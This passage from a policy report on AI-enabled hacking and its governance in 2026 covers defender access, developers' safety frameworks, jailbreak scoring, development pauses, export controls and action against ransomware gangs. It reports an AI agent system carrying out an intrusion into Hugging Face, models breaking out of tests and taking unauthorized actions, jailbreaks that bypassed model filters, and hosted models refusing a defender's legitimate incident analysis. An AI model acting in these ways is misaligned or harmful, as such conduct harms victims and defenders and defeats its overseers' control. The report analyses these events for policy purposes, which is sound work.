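Patching is harder for utilities and factories, which may run control equipment for decades and have to interrupt production to update it. Hendrix and Faler quote Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, as warning in November that there "won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". There are few public figures on how fast hospitals, schools and utilities patched in 2026, so it is difficult to say how far behind they are.

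Anthropic added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications when it expanded Glasswing in June. The roughly 150 new organisations came from more than 15 countries, so most of the world's governments and utilities still had no direct place in the project. By August Anthropic was working with the US government to admit more operators of critical infrastructure, but the strict security requirements for joining exclude the operators with the worst security.

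A model that finds flaws would not help a small hospital much. The hospital can't rewrite the software in its scanners, and it already has more patches than it can install. It needs people to install them, or a supplier who installs them automatically.

### When the safeguards stopped a defender

Restrictions cause a different problem for organisations that do have skilled staff, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when commercial models refused to help it investigate an intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent system that uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on the machine that processed it. From there, the agents collected passwords and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

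Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events, work out what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. But Fortune (2026) reported that the log was full of attack commands and that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Using GLM-5.2, the team finished in hours what it thought would normally have taken days.

OpenAI acknowledged that a combination of its own models, including one it had not yet released, had driven the intrusion. Since no criminal or state hacker was behind it, we can learn little from it about how hackers get their models. But it is a case where a filter screened requests by their content when what mattered was who was making them and why.

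Verified access could have prevented the refusals, but only if the company had arranged it beforehand. Anthropic currently aims to process individual applications within two days, which is about as long as this attack lasted. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

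A local model also lets a victim analyse an intrusion without sending sensitive data to anyone else, which no access programme can match. Hugging Face did this with a log that referred to stolen passwords. The drawback is that a local model needs hardware to run on. Hugging Face had spare servers, but most small victims of an intrusion would not.

### How much wider access would help

Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies for their models, because the companies set the price, decide who gets access and can change the rules, and outsiders can't inspect the models. They want defenders to combine open and closed models with conventional testing tools, and to measure success by confirmed improvements in security instead of the number of flaws reported.

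The developers say they agree on the aim. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for people who have earned more trust. They dispute whether everyone can have the strongest model without conditions. In May Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for that, and that an unprotected release would make attacks cheaper for almost anyone.

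The expansion of Mythos 5 in August was meant to give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Any company with an enterprise plan can now have Claude Security scan its code with Mythos 5. Anthropic says the scan returns a list of flaws, each with its type, severity rating, confidence level and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Customers cannot ask Mythos 5 follow-up questions, and they fix the flaws with whichever ordinary Claude model they already have. Security companies are building similar tools for sorting alerts and fixing flaws, so a customer might benefit from Mythos 5 without knowing it.

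This seems a good arrangement for companies that write software, since the people who receive the findings can fix them. But a list of flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits. Somebody who passed off a popular open-source program as their own code could have an open-weight model write exploits from the findings. An enterprise account makes such a person easier to trace, but limiting the tool's output doesn't remove the risk. A tool built for one task also can't help with an unexpected one. Hugging Face needed a model that would discuss 17,000 strange commands with it, which a patch generator couldn't have done.

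Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software, automate the work or try to eliminate whole classes of flaw. Credits pay for more use of Claude, which could shorten the checking and the writing of fixes, but they don't pay volunteers to review the results. Anthropic had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, compared with the $100 million in credits it had promised the project. If repairs are held up by a shortage of maintainers' time, the share given as money looks too small.

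The case for wider access is therefore strongest for companies that can repair their own code and for teams investigating an attack. For open-source projects, letting thousands more people search for bugs with the best models could add to the backlog of unfixed bugs unless those people also submit tested fixes.

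## Whether companies keep their limits when rivals do not

Defenders keep their head start only while every developer with a comparable model restricts it. No company can be sure its rivals will, and companies' policies handle that uncertainty differently.

### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, which means the company wrote the rules and can change them. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

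The biggest change came in February 2026. Under the original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that is much weaker than a promise to do so.

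Voluntary promises still have some force. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. Once most developers take a precaution, a victim can more easily sue one that didn't. A company that breaks a public promise also risks public anger and government action, though only if people are paying attention. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

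### The least restrictive capable model

A hacker who can choose between models will use whichever gives the most help after safeguards. Suppose one company's model would give a hacker 100 units of help without filters, but its filters block 90% of that, leaving 10. A rival's model has no filters and gives 80, so the hacker uses that one. Better filters on the first model would make no difference to this hacker. Removing them would give the hacker another 20 units, so the first company's restraint reduces the help available by 20. That reduction shrinks to zero as the rival's model catches up. But if the attack needs at least 90 units of help, the rival's model is not enough, and the first company's filters prevent the attack.

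Protection is also harder to maintain when more companies have a capable model. If five companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping their models restricted for a year, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten companies, it is 35%.

The least restrictive company may be one that keeps its weights private. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at the non-profit Far.ai got past the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A closed developer can at least fix its filters when somebody finds a jailbreak.

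Wildeford describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Invented profits for one company show how it works:

| | Rival restricts its model | Rival releases its model |
|---|---|---|
| Company restricts its model | 8 | 3 |
| Company releases its model | 10 | 5 |

The company earns 2 more by releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and each earns 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had restricted.

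Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful company can change these incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which employees, customers and the press reward responsible companies and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example above, lost staff, lost customers or lawsuits would have to reduce a company's payoff from releasing the model by more than 2 before restriction became the better choice.

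Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

For hacking, the Race to the Top seems plausible among American developers that keep their weights private. Anthropic and OpenAI ended 2026 with similar systems of vetted access, though OpenAI started its programme first, so it wasn't simply copying Anthropic. The incentives are weaker for a company that publishes its weights. Many of its users never sign a contract with it, and they may have chosen its model partly because it refuses less.

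A company's limits still help when its rivals don't adopt them. They keep hackers from using the company's more advanced capabilities until another developer catches up, which took open-weight developers about seven months in the case of Mythos Preview. They also withhold the answers that others would need to train a model to copy the restricted skills. Both benefits end when a rival publishes an equally good model.

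### Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's rules on hacking

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treat hacking quite differently in their policies. Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company began rewriting it in August 2026. Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
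|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for hacking | None | Two levels, High and Critical | A capability level for cyber misuse |
| What it triggers | Nothing specific to hacking | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | A safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | Management, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
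| What happens if rivals are less careful | Anthropic isn't bound by its industry recommendations | OpenAI may loosen its requirements, on four conditions | Google notes that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, which is surprising because hacking was the reason it started withholding models. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted Mythos Preview in April without being required to by its thresholds.

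Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. Neither would stop it from releasing a model that was very good at hacking but did not meet that definition.

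The policy also covers the argument that a risky model adds little risk because rivals' models are just as risky. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

OpenAI's High level covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit important flaws. A Critical model could, for example, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, recommends what safeguards each model needs.

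When OpenAI announced this framework, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the last is easy to meet when the rival's model has hardly any safeguards. A release like that of Kimi K3.1 Pro could give OpenAI grounds to adjust its requirements.

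In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was about to finish. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By mid-November it had launched an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework allows a release once the safeguards are sufficient, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its rules. But it shows that much depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what is sufficient, and that the company can rewrite the rules while it is applying them.

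Google treats hacking as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Before general release, a governance body inside Google must approve a safety case (an argument that severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level), according to a summary by ConductAtlas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold. According to a review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the section on governance is thin and Google still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

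### Chinese open-weight developers

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, according to The Next Web. The company, then called Zhipu, was among those that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish such a framework.

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. It judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

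The contrast matters most for beginners, who may not know how to remove a model's refusals. An open-weight developer's most important safeguard is deciding what to publish. Since Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, outsiders can't tell what ability, if any, would lead the company to withhold a model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all.

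Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot weakened the model's ability to write exploits. This suggests that American developers would be wrong to assume that a Chinese rival will always release everything it can build.

### Standards that move with public models

A company can also relax its limits without changing its policy if it sets them by comparison with models and tools that are already public.

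Anthropic bases part of its filtering on what other models can do. After restoring Fable 5 in July, it said it wanted to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many of those models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix the flaw too. Anthropic should therefore block less as other models improve. Some limits don't depend on this comparison. For example, Anthropic blocks exploit development and ransomware on Fable 5 even though attackers can get help with both elsewhere.

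#### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks depends on the comparison much more heavily. It has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
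- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the assessment stops, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add up the scores to get a level. Anthropic can raise that level if it thinks the result understates the danger, but can't lower it.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw just before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

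A jailbreak might let Fable 5 find a kind of flaw that no open-weight model can find. If an open-weight model can find such flaws five months later, a new assessment would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though Fable 5 would still give the attacker the same help.

#### Beam

The American company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes Beam as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2. Reflection assessed the model's offensive cyber ability itself and had the security firm Irregular evaluate it before release.

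Some of the safety claims for Beam are also relative. On average, it refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection presents Beam's refusal rate as the highest among the open-weight models with the best trade-offs between the two. Beam improves on a model that refuses nothing, at least for people who use it as released. But Reflection is comparing it with a field in which developers have often made little effort on safety, and Beam still complied with about one harmful request in nine.

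The same reasoning could apply to the decision to publish a model. A developer whose model is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2 could argue that releasing it would give hackers almost nothing new, because GLM-5.2 has been available for months. The next developer could then make the same argument, citing both models.

#### A sensible comparison or a ratchet

The case for relative standards is strong when a company is deciding whether to answer a particular request. Refusing to find a flaw that any free scanner can find hinders defenders without hindering attackers. Hugging Face had this problem as a defender when hosted models wouldn't analyse its intruder's commands. A developer with limited staff should also spend its time on jailbreaks that give attackers help they can't get elsewhere.

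The case against them is that the baseline can rise but never fall, because nobody can recall published weights. If each of ten releases increases total harm by 3%, each developer can reasonably call its own contribution small, but together the releases increase harm by 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Developers also help set the baseline when they publish weights or fail to stop distillation.

Which models count as "widely available" also matters. A rival's closed model may have the same ability, but attackers who use it face the rival's filters and monitoring. If two developers of closed models each treat the other's model as the baseline, both can relax their limits, and attackers gain help that neither company gave them before.

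In one part of its policy, Anthropic keeps rivals' later releases from making a dangerous model look harmless. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and suggests comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

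A fixed baseline would work badly for everyday hacking requests, because a developer using a 2023 baseline would have to block much of what ordinary programmers now do with AI. A fixed baseline makes more sense for decisions about publishing weights, because publication changes what is available to everyone. A developer could use the current baseline for its filters and a fixed one for releases, and report both so that outsiders could see how far they had diverged.

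### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies sometimes slowed down despite competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July intrusion into Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. In August OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

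Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal a temporary pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning. It adds that neither company was stopping.

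On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, as Parekh (2026) wrote in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already spoken against the idea. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

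The companies made these pauses mainly to stop their own models from breaking out of tests, and the pauses had little to do with criminal or state hackers. Anthropic's measures of 30 November are more relevant. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

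#### What the estimate of two to three days measures

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the training delay would achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low.

The figure comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic delays one training run by about 42 days, but its researchers keep working and can use what they learn in later runs, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Lifland's milestones are AI that could fully automate AI research and AI that could do nearly all office work. He was not estimating how long hackers would wait for a model as good as Mythos 5, or how much Anthropic would reduce the risk of theft by improving its security during the six weeks.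 His figure also doesn't cover the pause in general release, which keeps new models from Anthropic's ordinary customers even if they are already trained.

Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimated that it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

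Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since Anthropic may give up six weeks of its commercial lead while postponing the most dangerous AI by a few days.

The effect of a delay at Anthropic on hackers depends on what other developers do. If open-weight models trail Anthropic's by five months and their developers keep working while Anthropic makes no progress for six weeks, the gap shrinks to about three and a half months. Hackers don't get a better open model any sooner, but the best model they can't obtain is less far ahead of the open ones. If the open-weight developers rely on distilling Anthropic's newest models, the delay may slow them too.

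Anthropic concluded in one report, as summarised by Fudan University, that a developer that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. It proposed that leading developers in several countries pause together under the same conditions, with some way of verifying that each had done so.

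## What governments can enforce that companies cannot

AI companies can ask rivals to slow down but cannot compel them, and they have no power over a hacker who runs somebody else's model. Governments can order a product off the market, cut a foreign company off from the chips it trains on, and put people in prison. Most of these powers restrict the supply of models, so they can delay an attacker who is still waiting for a capable model but do little about one who already has it on their own machines. Only measures aimed at the attackers themselves work regardless of which model they use.

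### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw frontier models for the first time. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

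Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the letter gave no details of the danger and that a US official confirmed little more than that the department had sent it. The cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's filters and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites press reports of a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding zero-days. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix it.

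The department relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also advised that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department normally sends such letters to stop sales to particular customers, such as Chinese chip buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic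 customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on older and weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order kept nothing in the Amazon report from a hacker who could use a Chinese model.

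These were Anthropic's own tests, and the government did not publish its evidence. Officials also had a better reason to act than the flaws in the report. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and such a jailbreak could have given the public much of what Anthropic reserved for its partners. Someone who feared that a narrow bypass might widen could reasonably suspend the model before testing it. That argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders could use. Officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised access to restricted models, but the order cut off the defenders as well as any intruders.

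On 26 June the department let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests.

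The order worked within hours because Anthropic held the weights. A similar order to Moonshot could not have withdrawn the copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The executive order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

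The government's handling of OpenAI's next release looked much like licensing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, since a president who approves models in secret could hold back a critic's model and approve a friend's.

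The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

Thirty days of testing might reveal a weak filter before hackers find it. But the framework depends on developers volunteering, and a Chinese company about to publish its weights has no reason to volunteer. Other parts of the executive order may do more against attackers who already have good models. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. It also directed CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

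### California and the European Union

California and the EU have written binding rules for developers:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable since | January 2026 | August 2026, for general-purpose models |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, describe the risks of new models, report serious incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents |
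| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over releases | None | The European Commission can order a model off the EU market |

SB 53 does little against hackers. It covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang directs the model step by step would probably fall outside that definition, as would nearly all ordinary ransomware attacks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

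The EU's powers are stronger, and they apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, including Chinese companies. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the Act nor the guidance on complying with it states how much a developer must reduce a risk, so companies still largely decide for themselves. If a developer published its model's weights, the Commission could fine it and order it to stop offering the model in Europe, but ransomware groups outside the EU could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

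### Cutting off the chips

Governments can make new foreign models harder to train, though they can't withdraw existing ones. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies got round this by renting chips that stay in other countries.

A new US rule closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant"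 computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Most American-owned buyers there are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Data centres that work as one system are counted together. The threshold limits training far more than use. Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3, so a hacker could rent enough to run a copy and stay far below the threshold.

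#### Is it slowing Chinese laboratories?

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late, and attributes the delay to the new rule and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation.

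Both articles appeared on 26 November, when the rule was a week old. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. So the rule can hardly have caused much of the delay to GLM-5.5 by itself. Moonshot's figure is a forecast of the effect of a complete cut-off.

A longer interval between releases would leave hackers who depend on open-weight models further behind the best closed models. Suppose each of a company's models is four and a half months behind on the day it is released. The company's best model would then be seven and a half months behind on average if it released one every six months, and ten and a half if it released one every 12 months. Hackers could avoid some of that delay by switching to whichever company had released a model most recently, unless the chip shortage slowed every company.

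Earlier chip controls had mixed results. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips with more efficient algorithms and model designs.

The November rule also removed an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The category would have made little difference to hackers because it did not cover published weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, of which chips are the most obvious.

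The US government has considered acting directly against Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to the legal publication Lawfare, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. If American hosting companies could no longer offer Chinese models, hackers without their own hardware would have to rent from hosts abroad, and defenders who rely on the American hosts would also lose access.

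### China's draft controls on its own exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or an API. The American order of June, by contrast, treated such use as an export.

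Technology already public through an open-source release or a paper is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until it adopts a final list, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Under these terms Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, since its weights are already public. If the ministry counts the first publication of a model's weights as an export, it could refuse permission for a future model that it considered too good at hacking. It could also use this power for commercial or military advantage, by keeping the best Chinese models for Chinese users. The draft would not keep any model from China's own intelligence services.

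### Acting on the attackers

Police and prosecutors do not need to know which model a hacker used. The June executive order told the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against hacking and fraud. Governments can arrest hackers and seize their servers, domain names or money. They can also impose sanctions, which make it illegal to do business with the people named and can stop victims from paying a ransom. These measures may deter other people by making the risk seem too high.

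The action against LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, is one of the best-measured recent operations against criminal hackers. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners, including the FBI and Europol, seized the group's servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and announced two arrests, in Poland and Ukraine. In May the British, American and Australian governments named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader and imposed sanctions on him. The National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and that the number of criminals working with the group had dropped from 194 to 69.

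But LockBit had new servers running within days of the seizure, and it released a new version of its software in 2025. Some of its former partners presumably joined other gangs. Ransomware payments worldwide fell by about 35% in 2024, according to the analysis company Chainalysis, which gave law enforcement part of the credit. So law enforcement had some effect, but Western police could not arrest Khoroshev as long as he stayed in Russia.

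A gang that loses its servers can download an open-weight model again the same day. It is harder to replace frozen money, or the trust of partners who have just learned the police were reading the group's records. AI can also increase a criminal's risk of arrest by making more attacks possible. If each attack carries a 0.1% chance of leading to an arrest, using AI to make 500 attacks instead of ten raises the total risk from about 1% to about 39%. That risk exists only where the local police are willing to make the arrest.

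State hackers are harder to reach. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused him of stealing COVID-19 research from universities and joining a large campaign against Microsoft email servers, on the orders of the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security. His lawyer said the police had the wrong man. The alleged crimes dated from 2020 and 2021, and a second man charged with him was still at large. Two months after the arrest, Anthropic detected the Claude Code espionage campaign. The arrest evidently did not deter all state hackers, though one arrest could not be expected to stop a government's operations.

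Pressure on a government that sponsors hackers has worked at least once, for a while. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. That September, the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye saw intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fall sharply, although the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

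In August 2026, according to Just Security, a US presidential memorandum set up a programme that lets private companies, under federal control, spy on and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. A group qualifies if it commits cybercrime against Americans, unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or works wholly under that government's direction. The government assumes there is no such link unless intelligence agencies provide clear evidence of one. Many hacking groups have looser ties to a state, so a company could attack one that Moscow or Beijing chooses to defend. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, but it does not rule out AI agents, which might go beyond their targets. The programme is too new for anyone to know what it achieves.

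### Four views of what governments should do

#### Mandatory review of releases

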